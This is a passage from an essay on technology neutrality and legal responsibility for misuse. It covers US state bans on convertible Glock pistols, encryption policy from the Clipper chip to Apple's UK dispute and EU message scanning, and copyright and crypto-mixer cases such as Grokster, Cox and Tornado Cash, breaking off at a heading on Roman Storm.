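A legislature can also ban the design without deciding whether anyone is to blame for it. The 2005 Act restricts lawsuits, so it does not prevent such a ban.

California did this with Assembly Bill 1127, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 July 2026. Licensed dealers may no longer sell semi-automatic pistols that people can readily convert. The law identifies these pistols partly by a type of trigger part that Glocks have. Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel (2026) says the bill is meant to push manufacturers to change their guns. He cites a 2022 shooting near the state Capitol in Sacramento that killed six people and wounded a dozen, in which at least one of the weapons had been converted.

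The NRA, two other gun-rights groups, a dealer and two residents challenged the bill on 13 October 2025 in *Jaymes v. Bonta*. They argued that the Second Amendment protects guns in common use for lawful purposes, and that Glocks are as common as any. In March 2026, both sides asked for a pause because they were in talks that might resolve the case (*Joint Motion to Stay Proceedings*, 2026). The judge dismissed the suit at both sides' request on 13 April without deciding the Second Amendment question, according to the docket kept by the Firearms Policy Coalition, one of the plaintiffs.

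The coalition and its allies continued the challenge by asking on 1 July to add the claim to *Renna v. Bonta*, an older case about which handguns California lets dealers sell. The *Fourth Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) in that case lists Danielle Jaymes and the NRA as plaintiffs. In August the plaintiffs asked the court to suspend the ban, according to HuntingLife's *SAF Files Motion for Preliminary Injunction in CA Glock Ban Lawsuit* (2026).

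The US Justice Department filed its own suit on 1 July. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of California*, a judge refused an emergency order on 9 July, partly because the government was using a civil rights statute in a novel way and partly because Californians could still acquire the pistols through the law's exceptions. By 28 November she had not ruled on the government's request for a longer-lasting injunction or California's request to dismiss the case.

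Soon after California passed the law, Glock announced design changes to its pistols but denied that the law was the reason, as NRA-ILA (2026) noted. The retailer Target Sports USA (2026) calls the newer lines the V series and Gen 6, and wrote in June that it was unclear whether they would satisfy a similar law in Connecticut. The timing suggests a connection, but it isn't an admission. American courts generally don't accept a later safety improvement as proof that the earlier design was at fault, because companies might otherwise avoid making improvements. Plaintiffs can sometimes use an improvement to show that a change was feasible, if the company disputes that it was.

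Connecticut's ban shows how such laws can fail. It applied only to newly made pistols and was due to begin on 1 October 2026, but Judge Kari Dooley blocked it the day before. She saw no adequate explanation of why a pistol made on 30 September needed no regulation while an identical one made a day later was too dangerous to sell (Hutchison, 2026, *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho*). Legislators often exempt existing goods to spare people who already have them, but here the exemption counted as evidence that the goods were not so dangerous. The block is temporary (Dwyer, 2026, *Judge pauses CT ban on sale of 'convertible pistols'*), and the state says it will keep defending the law.

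Maryland's ban takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to NRA-ILA's *NRA Files Lawsuit Challenging Maryland’s Glock Ban* (2026). The NRA sued the day the governor signed it. Knighton's *Glock Sues Maryland Over Gun Ban* (2026) reported in November that Glock had also sued.

### The industry's reply

Gun makers and their supporters point out that the switch is already illegal. Under federal law, as Glock told the New Jersey court, a person who has a switch unlawfully possesses a machine gun, even without a pistol to put it in. When New York passed its own design law in May 2026, the Republican state senator Mark Walczyk objected, "There's already laws on the books". *Gun groups sue over NY law* (Vielkind, 2026) quotes him and adds that many New York police officers carry the pistol that opponents say the law bans.

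This objection is right about the law but doesn't show that the law is sufficient. O'Neal reported in November 2026 that detectives in Hennepin County, Minnesota, had seized nearly 1,000 switches. Supporters of the existing rules can cite the seizure as proof that police are enforcing them, but critics can cite it as proof that the parts are easy to get. Sam Levy of the gun-control group Everytown attributes the spread of conversions to 3D printing. If he is right, that is a practical reason to regulate the pistols as well, because officials can inspect a few factories much more easily than thousands of home printers.

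The industry also says that a third party commits the crime. After the Mexico ruling, Smith & Wesson's lawyer Noel Francisco told the ABA Journal that his client was "not legally responsible for criminals misusing that product to hurt people". In Glock's case, other people make or sell the part, fit it and fire the gun, and Glock controls none of these steps. The company would add that its pistols are reliable and popular, so a forced redesign would burden millions of lawful owners because of what a few criminals do. The third party's role is a good reason not to treat Glock as though it had fired the shots, but a weaker reason to ignore the pistol's design. Several people can share responsibility for one injury, and product law regularly holds a maker liable alongside a careless or even malicious user.

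Another argument is that someone with enough skill can alter nearly any design. The plaintiffs in a Maryland case, quoted by the trade site Gun Talk, object to a ban on pistols "merely because someone can convert those firearms into something that they are not". Taken literally, a rule against convertible guns might cover every semi-automatic pistol, because all of them can in principle be converted. New York's law is meant to avoid this by covering only pistols that people can readily alter "by hand or with common household tools". Whether a pistol is covered is then a matter of degree, as the substitution claim was in Boston. Redesigning Glocks would achieve little if criminals could convert other pistols just as easily. But New Jersey alleges that Glocks are unusually easy to convert, and if so, many of the people who now fit switches might not manage a harder conversion. Counting conversions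 by make of pistol, before and after a redesign, would help to settle this.

Matters of degree also create uncertainty for the company. In its Connecticut suit, Glock argued that the ban should not cover its guns and was unconstitutionally vague if it did, according to Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Ban On 'Convertible Pistols' Is Too Vague*. It later complained that officials would not say whether particular pistols were legal, as Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Wouldn't Clarify Convertible Pistol Sale Ban* reported. That complaint is fair, because a state that wants a company to remove a weakness should be able to tell the company when it has succeeded.

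### A weakness left in the design

Applying Miller's test for embodied values to a Glock, as to the bars on the city bench, requires comparing it with other designs. The parts that make conversion easy also fire the pistol in ordinary use, which gives them another justification, so the Glock seems at first to fail the test. If Glock could make an equally reliable pistol at a similar price without the weakness, however, ordinary firing would justify having a trigger mechanism, but not this one. New Jersey's allegation about Europe therefore matters a good deal. Even if it is true, the saving from not retooling a factory might be a reasonable justification for a while, though less so as the number of shootings grew.

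Suppose one company adds a feature to its pistol so that gangs can convert it, while another designs a pistol in good faith, learns years later that gangs are converting it, and keeps selling it. The first company is clearly worse. It wants the crimes to happen, or at least wants the sales that depend on them, so it might well count as an accomplice under Kagan's standard. The second may only be indifferent, which does not make it an accomplice. New Jersey's phrase "deliberately designed" could describe either company, because it may mean that Glock chose a design that turned out to be convertible or that Glock chose the design to make conversion possible. The allegations about warnings and refusals mostly support the milder reading.

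Product liability law gives much less weight to the difference between the two companies. Liability depends on whether a company could foresee the misuse and had a workable alternative, and once the second company knows about the conversions, the answers may be the same for both. "Failing to remove" is also a slightly misleading description of what the second company does. It has no control over pistols it sold before it learned of the problem, and leaving those alone is an omission. But it chooses to build each later pistol in the old way.

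Redesigning the pistols Glock makes next year would have a limited effect, because the convertible ones already in circulation will work for decades.

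## Encryption, from the Clipper chip to Apple's dispute with Britain

New Jersey wants Glock to remove a weakness from its pistols, whereas governments worried about encryption have usually asked companies to build in a weakness, or to keep one they planned to remove. The regulation claim, that the law should target harmful uses and leave the tool alone, is strongest for encryption, though the reason has little to do with neutrality.

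### How end-to-end encryption works

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. In ordinary cloud storage, the company keeps a copy of the key. With end-to-end encryption, only the devices at each end have the keys, so the company can't read the data it carries.

Two phones that have never been in contact have to agree on a key while strangers may be listening. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to do this in 1976, which can be shown with small numbers. The numbers 23 and 5 are public. Ana's phone secretly picks 6, raises 5 to the power of 6, divides the result by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. Ben's phone secretly picks 7, does the same and sends 17. Ana's phone then raises 17 to the power of 6, and Ben's raises 8 to the power of 7. Both phones divide their results by 23 and get a remainder of 12, which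 is their key.

An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 17, but needs one of the secret numbers to calculate 12. With numbers this small, she can find one by trial and error. Messaging apps use related methods with enormous numbers, and nobody knows how to find the secret numbers on an ordinary computer quickly enough to be useful.

The remainder is 12 whoever Ana and Ben are, even if they are planning a robbery. A designer can add a third key for the police, but that key would work equally well for a detective with a warrant, a corrupt employee or a foreign spy. People and procedures would have to check who is using it.

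### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration tried to add such a key in April 1993, when it announced the Clipper chip, a device for scrambling telephone calls. The approach was called key escrow, a slightly misleading name because the key was stored to benefit the government rather than the key's owner.

Clipper used Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the National Security Agency (NSA). Every chip had its own permanent key. The government would split a copy of that key between two agencies so that neither could use it alone. For each call, the two phones agreed on a new session key, and the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. The block contained the session key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key, plus the chip's serial number and a checksum. An agent with legal authority for a wiretap would read the serial number, collect both parts of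 the permanent key and use them to decrypt the session key. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, by the computer scientist Matt Blaze, explains that this worked however strong the cipher was.

To stop callers from evading the police with a false LEAF, the receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had verified the LEAF's checksum. But the checksum was only 16 bits long, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed that a caller could generate random blocks until one passed, which took around 40 minutes on average on the hardware he tested. The caller could then talk to an ordinary Clipper user, and the police could not use the LEAF to decrypt the conversation.

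The flaw did not let outsiders listen to calls. NIST (1994), the US government's standards agency, replied that the scheme still met its basic objective of secure calls that police could lawfully tap, and that it was "strictly voluntary" for the private sector. But under a voluntary scheme, criminals could buy a different product or encrypt their words before the chip did, so the police would mostly hear people who hadn't thought to do either.

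Clipper's commercial problems were at least as bad as its technical ones. Its cipher was secret, so outside experts couldn't examine it, and foreign companies had little reason to buy a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt. American executives worried that a government standard would become mandatory. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of Americans opposed the chip after hearing what it did. Hardly anyone outside government bought one, and the scheme failed within a few years.

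### Encryption as a munition

In the same years, the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon. It was on the State Department's munitions list, so exporting it required a licence. In practice, companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using some 250 computers. The weak ciphers outlasted the export rules, and in 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into falling back on export-grade keys from the 1990s.

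Philip Zimmermann, a programmer and peace activist, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. It soon spread abroad over the internet, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case without charges in January 1996. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's human-readable source code as a book. The export rules didn't cover books, and volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version into computers.

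A printed program could leave the country freely while the same text on a disk could not, and it was hard to see why. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper but needed a licence for the electronic version. Both men argued that the rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, and so violated the First Amendment.

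| Court | What it held | What became of the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| District court, California, 1996 (Bernstein) | Source code is speech, and the State Department's licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint | President Clinton moved the licensing to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 the court ruled against the new rules too |
| Ninth Circuit panel, May 1999 (Bernstein) | By two votes to one, the Commerce Department's rules on encryption source code were an unlawful prior restraint | The court withdrew the opinion in September 1999 |
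| District court, Ohio, 1998 (Junger) | Encryption source code is mainly functional, so the rules did not violate the First Amendment | The Sixth Circuit reversed it |
| Sixth Circuit, April 2000 (Junger) | The First Amendment protects source code, but the government may regulate what code does if it has a strong enough interest | The ruling stands, though it did not strike down the rules |

The Ninth Circuit's opinion was narrower than its reputation suggests. Judge Betty Fletcher objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that the rules lacked procedural safeguards such as firm deadlines. She limited the holding to source code and did not decide whether the First Amendment protects object code, the version that machines run. Internet Library, a digest of internet law, notes that Judge Bright joined her because source code lets programmers communicate with each other, but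 also saw merit in the dissent.

That opinion lasted less than five months before Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew it and announced that a larger panel would rehear the case. The rehearing never took place. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government loosened its rules first, and the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the district court in April 2000. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but lost there in 2003.

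The Bernstein opinion was withdrawn and binds no court, though people still cite it as having settled that code is speech. Junger did establish the point in one federal circuit, but it left the government considerable room to regulate. The speech argument, which some people now extend to AI weights, also fits poorly with the neutral tool argument. It protects source code because programmers express ideas in it, and no one claims that people express ideas in a tool such as a hammer.

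### The security argument

Blaze had found a flaw in one system, but in 1997 he and ten other specialists argued that the problem was general. Their report, *The Risks of Key Recovery*, covered the schemes that came after Clipper. The same eleven and four colleagues returned to the subject in 2015 with *Keys Under Doormats*, after American and British leaders had again asked for access.

1. Well-designed systems throw keys away. A messaging app can use a new key for every message and then delete it, so a thief who steals today's keys can't read what an eavesdropper recorded last year. Engineers call this forward secrecy. If the police are to read old messages, somebody has to keep a key that opens them.

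2. Access makes a system more complicated. The 1997 report envisaged thousands of products and tens of thousands of police agencies, with officers entitled to get keys at any hour without the user noticing. Mistakes are easy to make in a system that size and hard to find. The NSA's own designers had left one in Clipper.

3. The keys are a target. A spy who wants one person's messages has to break into that person's phone, but a spy who steals the access keys may be able to read everybody's.

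4. Other governments will want the same access. A company that has built it for Britain can no longer tell China that it is technically unable to help, and would have to refuse on other grounds.

This argument is a prediction about engineers and institutions, not a mathematical proof, so evidence can support or weaken it. An early piece of evidence came from Greece, where intruders in 2004 and 2005 took over the interception functions in Vodafone's telephone exchanges and listened to about a hundred people, including the prime minister.

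A larger case came to light in the United States in October 2024, when The Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had got into the systems that telephone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires the companies to make their networks ready for these taps. In November the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had copied many customers' call records and some information subject to court-ordered requests. By the end of the year, the White House said that nine telecoms companies had been affected. In December the cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging.

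This is good evidence that foreign intelligence services target interception systems, as the two reports predicted, but weaker evidence about escrowed keys. The hackers broke into the companies' wider networks, and public accounts don't show that they got in through the wiretap systems. The 1994 law also doesn't require a company to decrypt messages when it lacks the keys, so it never created a store of keys to encrypted messages.

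### The case for access

The police have a serious complaint about encryption. A judge can authorise a search of a suspect's home, parcels or car, and a British government spokesperson quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) said, "The online world is no different." But a warrant can't make a company hand over messages it is unable to read, and for some crimes those messages may be the best evidence.

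Child abuse investigators have the clearest figures. In 2023 the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of suspected online child exploitation, received 36.2 million reports, more than 30 million of them from Meta's services. That December, Meta began making end-to-end encryption the default on Facebook Messenger. In 2024 the center counted 29.2 million incidents, after adjusting for a change in how companies grouped their reports. That was about seven million fewer than the year before, and most of the drop was in Meta's figures. Britain's National Crime Agency has said that police work on online child abuse leads to about 800 arrests and protects about 1,200 children a month, and that companies' reports are an important source of leads.

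The number of reports doesn't show how many crimes or children are involved, and many reports concern copies of the same image. Encryption also doesn't end all reporting. WhatsApp, whose messages are end-to-end encrypted, sent about 1.4 million reports in 2023, based on things like profile photos and user complaints. Police figures aren't always reliable either. The FBI said for months that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. Even so, a change that hid so many messages probably hindered investigators.

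The fall in Meta's reports also counts against the substitution claim. Offenders could have moved to a better-protected service years earlier, but millions of incidents suggest that many never bothered. As with guns, only some offenders are determined enough to look for an alternative. Martin notes that officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals wouldn't simply switch services once they knew that police had access to one.

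Several proposals try to give the police some access without a master key.

In 2018 the GCHQ officials proposed that a provider could secretly add an investigator to a suspect's conversation. This would leave the cipher unchanged, but the provider would have to hide a participant from the other people in the chat, and anyone who gained control of the mechanism could do the same. Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, suggested a scheme for unlocking phones in police possession. Each phone would store its passcode in a form that only the manufacturer could decrypt, and unlocking a phone this way would permanently disable it. Requiring physical possession rules out mass surveillance, but the manufacturer would have to protect an extremely valuable key while using it for thousands of police requests.

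Another approach, client-side scanning, has the phone check images before it encrypts them. In 2021 Apple announced a version that would compare photos bound for its iCloud storage service with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and alert the company only after about 30 matches. Within weeks, researchers had produced harmless images with matching fingerprints. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. Disagreement over the technique continues, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). The Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection organisation, considers matching known images effective and compatible with privacy. A group of security researchers has argued that scanning on phones amounts to bulk interception spread across everybody's devices. Both could be right, since software that reliably finds abuse images would find political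 leaflets just as well if somebody changed the list of fingerprints.

Police can also hack a suspect's device with a warrant, and they have broken into whole phone services sold to criminals. Hacking is expensive, which discourages police from using it on people nobody suspects. But it also gives governments a reason to keep quiet about flaws that manufacturers could otherwise fix.

### Apple and the British government

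Apple's Advanced Data Protection (ADP) is an optional setting for iCloud. By default, Apple encrypts iCloud data but keeps the keys in its data centres, so it can help customers who are locked out and comply with warrants. With ADP on, the keys for backups, photos, notes and most other data stay on the customer's devices. Apple still holds the keys for mail, contacts and calendars.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the home secretary to give a company a "technical capability notice", a secret order to maintain the ability to help investigators. Britain gave Apple one in January 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, court documents indicated that it covered users worldwide and required Apple to remove protection from data where "reasonably practicable". After the Washington Post revealed the order in February, Apple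 withdrew Advanced Data Protection (ADP) from Britain. It also challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears surveillance cases.

The American government also objected. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued a new order in September, which Computer Weekly and Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describe as limited to British users. The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, a Reuters report, dates the new order to July. The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim in October 2025 because of a "change in circumstances", and Apple brought a second claim in July 2026.

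Throughout this time the government refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed. It had even wanted to keep Apple's name secret, which Singh and Johnson (2025), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, did not allow. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal went further. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, and found that it had not shown that saying so would damage national security. British newspapers had already reported the order, citing officials. "We all kind of knew this," wrote Schneier (2026), in *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order*. (Bruce Schneier is one of the security specialists who wrote both the 1997 and the 2015 reports.)

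The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) explains that Apple disputes whether the Act can be used to regulate a company's security services, and whether the notice interferes with privacy more than necessary. In late November, new users in Britain still couldn't turn ADP on. People who already had it would eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple had reportedly set no deadline.

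The government says that Apple has helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". Apple says it has never built a back door or master key and never will. Both statements may be true, because Apple already has the keys under the default settings.

This counts against the claim that safe access is impossible. For years Apple has held keys for a very large number of customers and used them to answer warrants, and nobody has publicly shown that a thief stole them all. The best reply is that Apple offered ADP to reduce the risk of such a theft, and the notice appears to deny that protection to British customers, hardly any of whom the police suspect of anything. Privacy International claims more broadly that weakening encryption for anybody creates weaknesses that hackers will exploit. That is a persuasive objection to a new access mechanism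 inside ADP, but less so to what Apple did, because withdrawing ADP from Britain left customers elsewhere with the same protection as before.

### The EU's message-scanning proposal

In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to scan for child sexual abuse material, including in end-to-end encrypted messages. Opponents call the proposal Chat Control. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member governments, dropped the obligation to scan from its negotiating position. Critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) said the new text would still pressure services to scan "voluntarily".

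Temporary EU rules allowing voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages lapsed in April 2026. The EU restored them in July, and they now run until 3 April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) notes that end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt.

Negotiators have also provisionally agreed to exclude end-to-end encrypted content from the permanent law, but they are still arguing about everything else people send. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, described the choice as between letting services scan all their users voluntarily and making them scan suspects. At least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover known abuse images, new images and grooming. The European Parliament insists on targeted searches with a judge's permission, as Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat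 will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*.

The campaigner Patrick Breyer (2026) writes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning just before the EU governments' ambassadors met on 2 December. That day, Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that important points remained open and that talks were due to finish on 8 December.

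The Parliament's position is close to the regulation claim, because it would direct searches at suspects and leave the design of messaging apps alone. The practical argument for the governments' position is that general scanning sometimes finds abusers whom nobody suspected, while a judge can approve a search only when somebody already suspects the user.

### Does encryption take sides?

Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, rejected the popular defence that encryption is only mathematics and therefore neutral. "Cryptography rearranges power", he wrote in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), because it determines who can do what and who can find out what. He concluded that this makes it political, and that cryptographers share responsibility for the kind they choose to build. One of his examples is identity-based encryption, in which a central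 authority computes every user's secret key. The mathematics is elegant, but key escrow is part of the design. Conventional encryption between two people tends to favour ordinary users instead.

The cypherpunks, a group of programmers and activists who started a mailing list in 1992, wanted encryption because it would shift power. One founder, Timothy May, had predicted in a manifesto that encryption would weaken governments' ability to tax and regulate. May accepted that criminals would use it too, and that some of the state's worries about this were valid, but he still wanted it to spread. Another founder, Eric Hughes, argued in 1993 that an open society needs privacy and that governments and companies would not grant it out of kindness, so programmers would have to write the software.

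Miller's test supports Rogaway, at least for whole systems. A messaging company that keeps no keys can't restore a customer's lost messages or search them for spam. It accepts these limits so that nobody in the middle, including the company itself, can read what people write. Nothing else would reasonably justify the design, so the system embodies privacy. Clipper's LEAF did nothing for the caller and existed only to give the government access, so it embodied a different value. But both kinds of system could use the same cipher. Skipjack would have scrambled a call equally well without a LEAF, so the value lies mainly in who holds the keys.

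The good argument for encryption is that it protects bank accounts, medical records, journalists' sources and the private lives of billions of people, and that no one has found a way to weaken it only for criminals. The benefits can be weighed against the harm to investigations, including the abused children whom the police fail to find. The second point rests on experience so far, and a better design could overturn it. Neither part of the argument depends on encryption being neutral. If an engineer invented a form of encryption that failed only for murderers, the old ciphers would be as neutral as before, but it would be much harder to argue against requiring the new one.

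## Criminal phone networks, file sharing and coin mixers

Nobody can tell from a phone's encryption whether its maker has done wrong, so American courts usually look at what the maker intended. This limits the responsibility claim, because a maker who intends the misuse can share the blame for it even if the tool is ordinary.

### Phantom Secure

Vincent Ramos ran Phantom Secure, a Canadian company that sold customised BlackBerry phones. Global News reported that subscribers could send encrypted texts through a network based in Panama and Hong Kong. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chief Executive and Four Associates Indicted for Conspiring with Global Drug Traffickers* (2018) announced charges that Ramos and four associates knowingly took part in a criminal enterprise that helped traffickers import and distribute drugs. Ramos pleaded guilty to racketeering conspiracy, and in May 2019 a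 judge sentenced him to nine years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $80 million. According to Times of San Diego's *CEO Sentenced to 9 Years for Providing Encrypted Cell Phones* (2019), prosecutors estimated that at least 7,000 of his phones were in use when the FBI arrested him.

Respectable companies offer much of what Phantom sold. Signal can't read its users' messages, Apple lets people erase a lost iPhone remotely, and both advertise privacy. Phantom differed in its customers and in what it promised them. The U.S. Department of Justice, citing court documents, says the company advertised its phones as impervious to wiretaps and legal requests for records. It also guaranteed that it would destroy evidence on a phone obtained by an informant or the police. According to prosecutors cited by Daily Hive, Phantom routinely wiped phones it knew the police had seized. New customers needed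 a reference from an existing one, which would help keep detectives out.

Canadian police officers posing as traffickers also recorded Ramos saying "we made it specifically for this [drug trafficking] too", Vice reported. The "too" suggests that the service had other purposes, although a U.S. Department of Justice press release said it was "designed with one purpose". Some customers may have wanted privacy for lawful reasons, but a company can conspire with its criminal customers even if it also has lawful ones. Because Ramos pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether the design would have been enough to convict him without the promises, the wiping and the recording.

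Phantom's customers then needed another supplier, and the FBI was secretly running one. Its ANOM encrypted phones sent investigators a copy of every message, and criminals in more than a hundred countries used them. This supports the substitution claim for users this determined. Courts also punished the people who sold the phones, one of whom received 63 months in prison for racketeering, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Because the phones didn't hide messages from the FBI, the sellers were guilty because of what they thought they were selling and to whom.

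### The video recorder rule

The legal test closest to the neutral tool argument comes from a copyright case about video recorders, *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Universal and Disney sued Sony because people were using its Betamax machines to tape television programmes. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a maker is not liable for its customers' copying if the product is capable of substantial non-infringing uses. Most owners taped a programme to watch it later, which the Court considered fair use. Some copyright holders, including the children's presenter Fred Rogers, did not object to the taping.

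The Court borrowed its reasoning from patent law. If a part is useful only for building someone else's patented machine, a court may presume that the seller intends buyers to use it that way. If the part also has substantial lawful uses, the court can't presume this, even when the seller knows that some buyers will break the law. The Sony rule therefore limits only what a court may infer from the product itself, and makers can still be responsible for what their customers do.

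The rule resembles Miller's test for embodied values, which also depends on whether there is some other justification. But Miller's test applies to each feature, while the Sony rule applies to the whole product. A recorder with one button that only pirates would want could satisfy the Sony rule and still embody a value under Miller's test.

### When the maker invites misuse

The companies Grokster and StreamCast thought the Sony rule protected them. Their free programs let people copy files directly from each other's computers without a central server, so the companies couldn't see who was copying what. A federal appeals court ruled for the companies because their software had lawful uses and they didn't know about specific infringements in time to stop them.

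The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Justice David Souter wrote that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement. The distributor's clear statements or other active steps must show that object.

According to the studios' statistician, nearly 90% of the files available on one of the networks were copyrighted. Souter relied more on the companies' own behaviour. Both had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright holders had sued. StreamCast drafted an advertisement that asked, "When the lights went off at Napster . . . where did the users go?" Nobody established whether it ran, but Souter thought even a draft showed the company's purpose. Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and StreamCast had blocked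 the internet addresses of firms it suspected of monitoring its users. Both companies made their money from advertising, so they earned more as people copied more. Souter added that neither the failure to filter nor the advertising income would be enough without other evidence of intent.

The justices left open how much lawful use counts as substantial. Three of them, led by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought the companies had produced too little evidence of lawful use. Three others, led by Stephen Breyer, wanted to keep the Sony rule as it was because inventors could tell in advance whether it protected them. Breyer also doubted that judges could settle technical disputes, such as whether Grokster could have built a working filter. His reasoning is a strong defence of file-sharing software, and it would hold even if the software were not value-neutral.

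### Knowing is not enough

Sony was a plaintiff in the next big case, in which its music company and other record labels sued Cox, an internet provider, over subscribers who pirated songs. Cox had received more than 160,000 notices of infringement, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. In about two years it disconnected 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A manager on the team that handled the notices had emailed "F the dmca!!!", referring to an American copyright law. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion in 2019.

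On 25 March 2026 all nine justices ruled for Cox (SCOTUSblog, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morgan Lewis, *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). A plaintiff can prove this intent in two ways, by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that it tailored the service to infringement. A similar test could reach an image generator made for producing abuse pictures. Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* notes that the majority also seemed to reject an older standard, under which a provider was liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it.

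Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have left room for other theories of liability. One was aiding and abetting, which Mexico had alleged against gun makers, as Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* explains.

The manager's email showed contempt for the law, but that does not prove Cox wanted its customers to break it. Cox also charged subscribers the same whether or not they pirated music, whereas Grokster's income depended on heavy use. A drawback of the ruling is that it gives internet providers much less reason to disconnect repeat infringers. Since 1998, federal law has offered providers protection from copyright damages if they do so, but they have less need of that protection if they are safe anyway.

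### A mixer its authors can't switch off

Tornado Cash is a harder case because its developers gave up control of the main program. It runs on Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a public record of every payment in a currency called ether. The record lists addresses instead of names, but anyone who learns a person's address can see all payments to and from it.

The Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) describes how the program, a type known as a mixer, breaks this trail. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, into a shared pool and receives a secret key. Whoever has the key can later withdraw 100 ether to a new address. The public record shows the deposit and the withdrawal but doesn't link them. The link would be obvious if only one person used the pool, but with thousands of users it is very hard to find.

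The developers uploaded Tornado Cash in 2019 and could change it at first. In 2020 they gave up the power to change its pools, in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants. Since then nobody has been able to alter the pools, remove them or block anyone from using them.

Some people had good reasons to use the coin mixer Tornado Cash. Tyler Almeida wanted to donate to Ukraine's war effort without Russian hackers tracing the gift to him. Kevin Vitale started using it after somebody connected his cryptocurrency to his home address. But the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, used it to launder stolen money. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which prohibited Americans from dealing with it.

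Almeida, Vitale and four other users sued, and the Fifth Circuit ruled for them on 26 November 2024. The sanctions law let the Treasury block foreigners' property. Judge Don Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody could own the locked pools because nobody could control them or keep others out. The Treasury also argued that the pools were a service, but Willett wrote that they were more like a tool used in performing one.

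The ruling depended on the meaning of "property" in a 1977 law rather than on the neutral tool argument. Willett called the government's worries about money laundering legitimate and suggested that Congress might update the law. He also pointed out that the sanctions hadn't disabled the pools, so the North Koreans could still withdraw their money. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that the reasoning may not protect projects whose organisers keep some control. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

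### The case against Roman Storm

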